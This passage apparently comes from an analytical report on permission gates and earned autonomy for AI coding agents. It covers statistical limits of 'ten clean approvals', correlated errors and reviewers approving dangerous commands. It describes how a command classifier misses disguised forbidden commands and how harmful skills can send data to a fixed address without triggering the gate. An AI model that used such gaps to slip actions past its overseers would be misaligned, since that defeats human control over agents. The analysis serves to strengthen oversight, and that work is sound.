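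The perfect score for stopping these actions is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same classifier decided which commands were forbidden and which to stop. A forbidden command that it failed to recognise would have run without being counted. In a separate test, the gate was given disguised commands that had the same effect as ones it knew, and it recognised only about half of them, averaged across the disguise techniques. An agent that rewords nearly every command could produce a disguised one without intending to deceive. The experiment is better evidence that clean skills often lead agents to actions a company may forbid than that the gate would catch them all.

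Some harmful skills never lead to a forbidden command. Taneja and Weber found one kind that sends messages to an address fixed in its instructions. A scanner that reads the whole skill can detect the address, but the gate has no command to classify.

The gate also interrupted work often, stopping 170 commands across the 53 skills, or about 3.2 per skill. Of these, 145 were in the general shell class, so letting that class run unattended would have reduced interruptions to about 0.5 per skill. The company then needs to know how good an agent's record must be before the agent can run such commands unattended.

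### How much ten approvals prove

A common answer is ten clean approvals, which is also the default in OATS. Suppose a share ε of an agent's actions in one class are failures, meaning actions that a careful reviewer would reject. If the actions are independent, the probability of *N* acceptable actions in a row is (1 − ε)^*N*. For 95% confidence, the company finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

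(1 − ε)¹⁰ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

Ten approvals therefore cannot exclude a failure rate of up to 25.9%. An agent that failed a quarter of the time would still have a 5.6% (0.75¹⁰) chance of passing the test. If every failure rate had been equally likely at the start, the chance that the next action fails would be one in twelve, or 8.3%, not 25.9%.

Solving for *N* gives the number of approvals needed to exclude rates above a chosen limit:

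*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

For a limit of 1%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the company needs 299 decisions in a row without a rejection. The last column below shows how many decisions a reviewer would make on average before reaching such a run, if the agent failed at exactly the limit and each rejection reset the count.

| Highest failure rate the company accepts | Clean approvals in a row | Average number of decisions |
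|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,919 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

Taneja and Weber propose failure-rate limits of 10% for tasks such as writing documentation, 5% for ordinary shell commands and 2% for changes to business logic. OATS does not yet apply different limits to different classes of action. At a 1% limit, an action that an agent takes once a month would need 25 years of approvals, so the calculation is often a reason not to automate. A 1% failure rate still matters for frequent actions, because 1,000 unattended actions would include about ten failures.

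The resets, which Taneja and Weber treat as a drawback, also undermine the 95% guarantee. It applies to a single attempt, and an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a long enough run of approvals. Under the rule of ten, an agent that fails 25.9% of the time would gain autonomy after about 73 decisions on average. A sounder rule would base autonomy on the agent's whole history, including rejections.

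### Are the approvals independent and similar?

The formula assumes that each action succeeds or fails independently of the others, but evidence from long tasks contradicts this. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a tool call that strayed from the usual path raised the chance that the next call would stray too by 22.7 percentage points. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of that gap, because they cause both the first error and the next. However, the paper also cites an experiment in which inserting errors into a model's history made its later answers less accurate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found that reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent.

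Clustered errors make a long clean record less informative. In the extreme case, suppose 300 approvals came from 15 sessions of 20 actions, and the actions in each session were either all right or all wrong. The company would effectively have 15 trials, and could exclude only failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%. Real sessions are less uniform, so this limit would lie between 1% and 18%. Counting sessions instead of actions would be more cautious.

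Removing the reviewer may make errors more frequent, because no one can stop the first mistake before the agent builds on it. The studies above suggest that an agent's next actions are more likely to go wrong when it continues from a mistake.

The assumption that past and future actions are similar is also doubtful. A new model, a changed skill or an unfamiliar task can make an old record irrelevant. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels of autonomy for coding agents and would automatically demote an agent whose results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. OATS keeps a separate record for each resource and class, but the general shell class is so broad that 59 approvals for listing files would count towards running almost any unfamiliar program. Forbidden commands that match none of the gate's patterns also fall into this class, so if a company let it run unattended, they would run without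 anyone seeing them.

### What an approval is worth

An approval counts as a successful trial only if the reviewer would have noticed a failure. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), another scheme for earned autonomy, points out that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the long series of approvals that the formula requires could make each approval worth less.

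If reviewers catch a share *c* of failures, an agent with failure rate ε has a (1 − *c*ε)^*N* probability of a clean run over *N* actions. With *c* at 13.6%, ten approvals can't rule out any failure rate, because even an agent that failed at every action would pass with a probability of 0.864¹⁰, or 23%. A run of 299 approvals would rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and ruling out rates above 1% would take roughly 2,200.

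The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most approvals with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people may review more carefully when asked about fewer and larger decisions. A company could measure *c* for its own reviewers the same way, by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that would never run.
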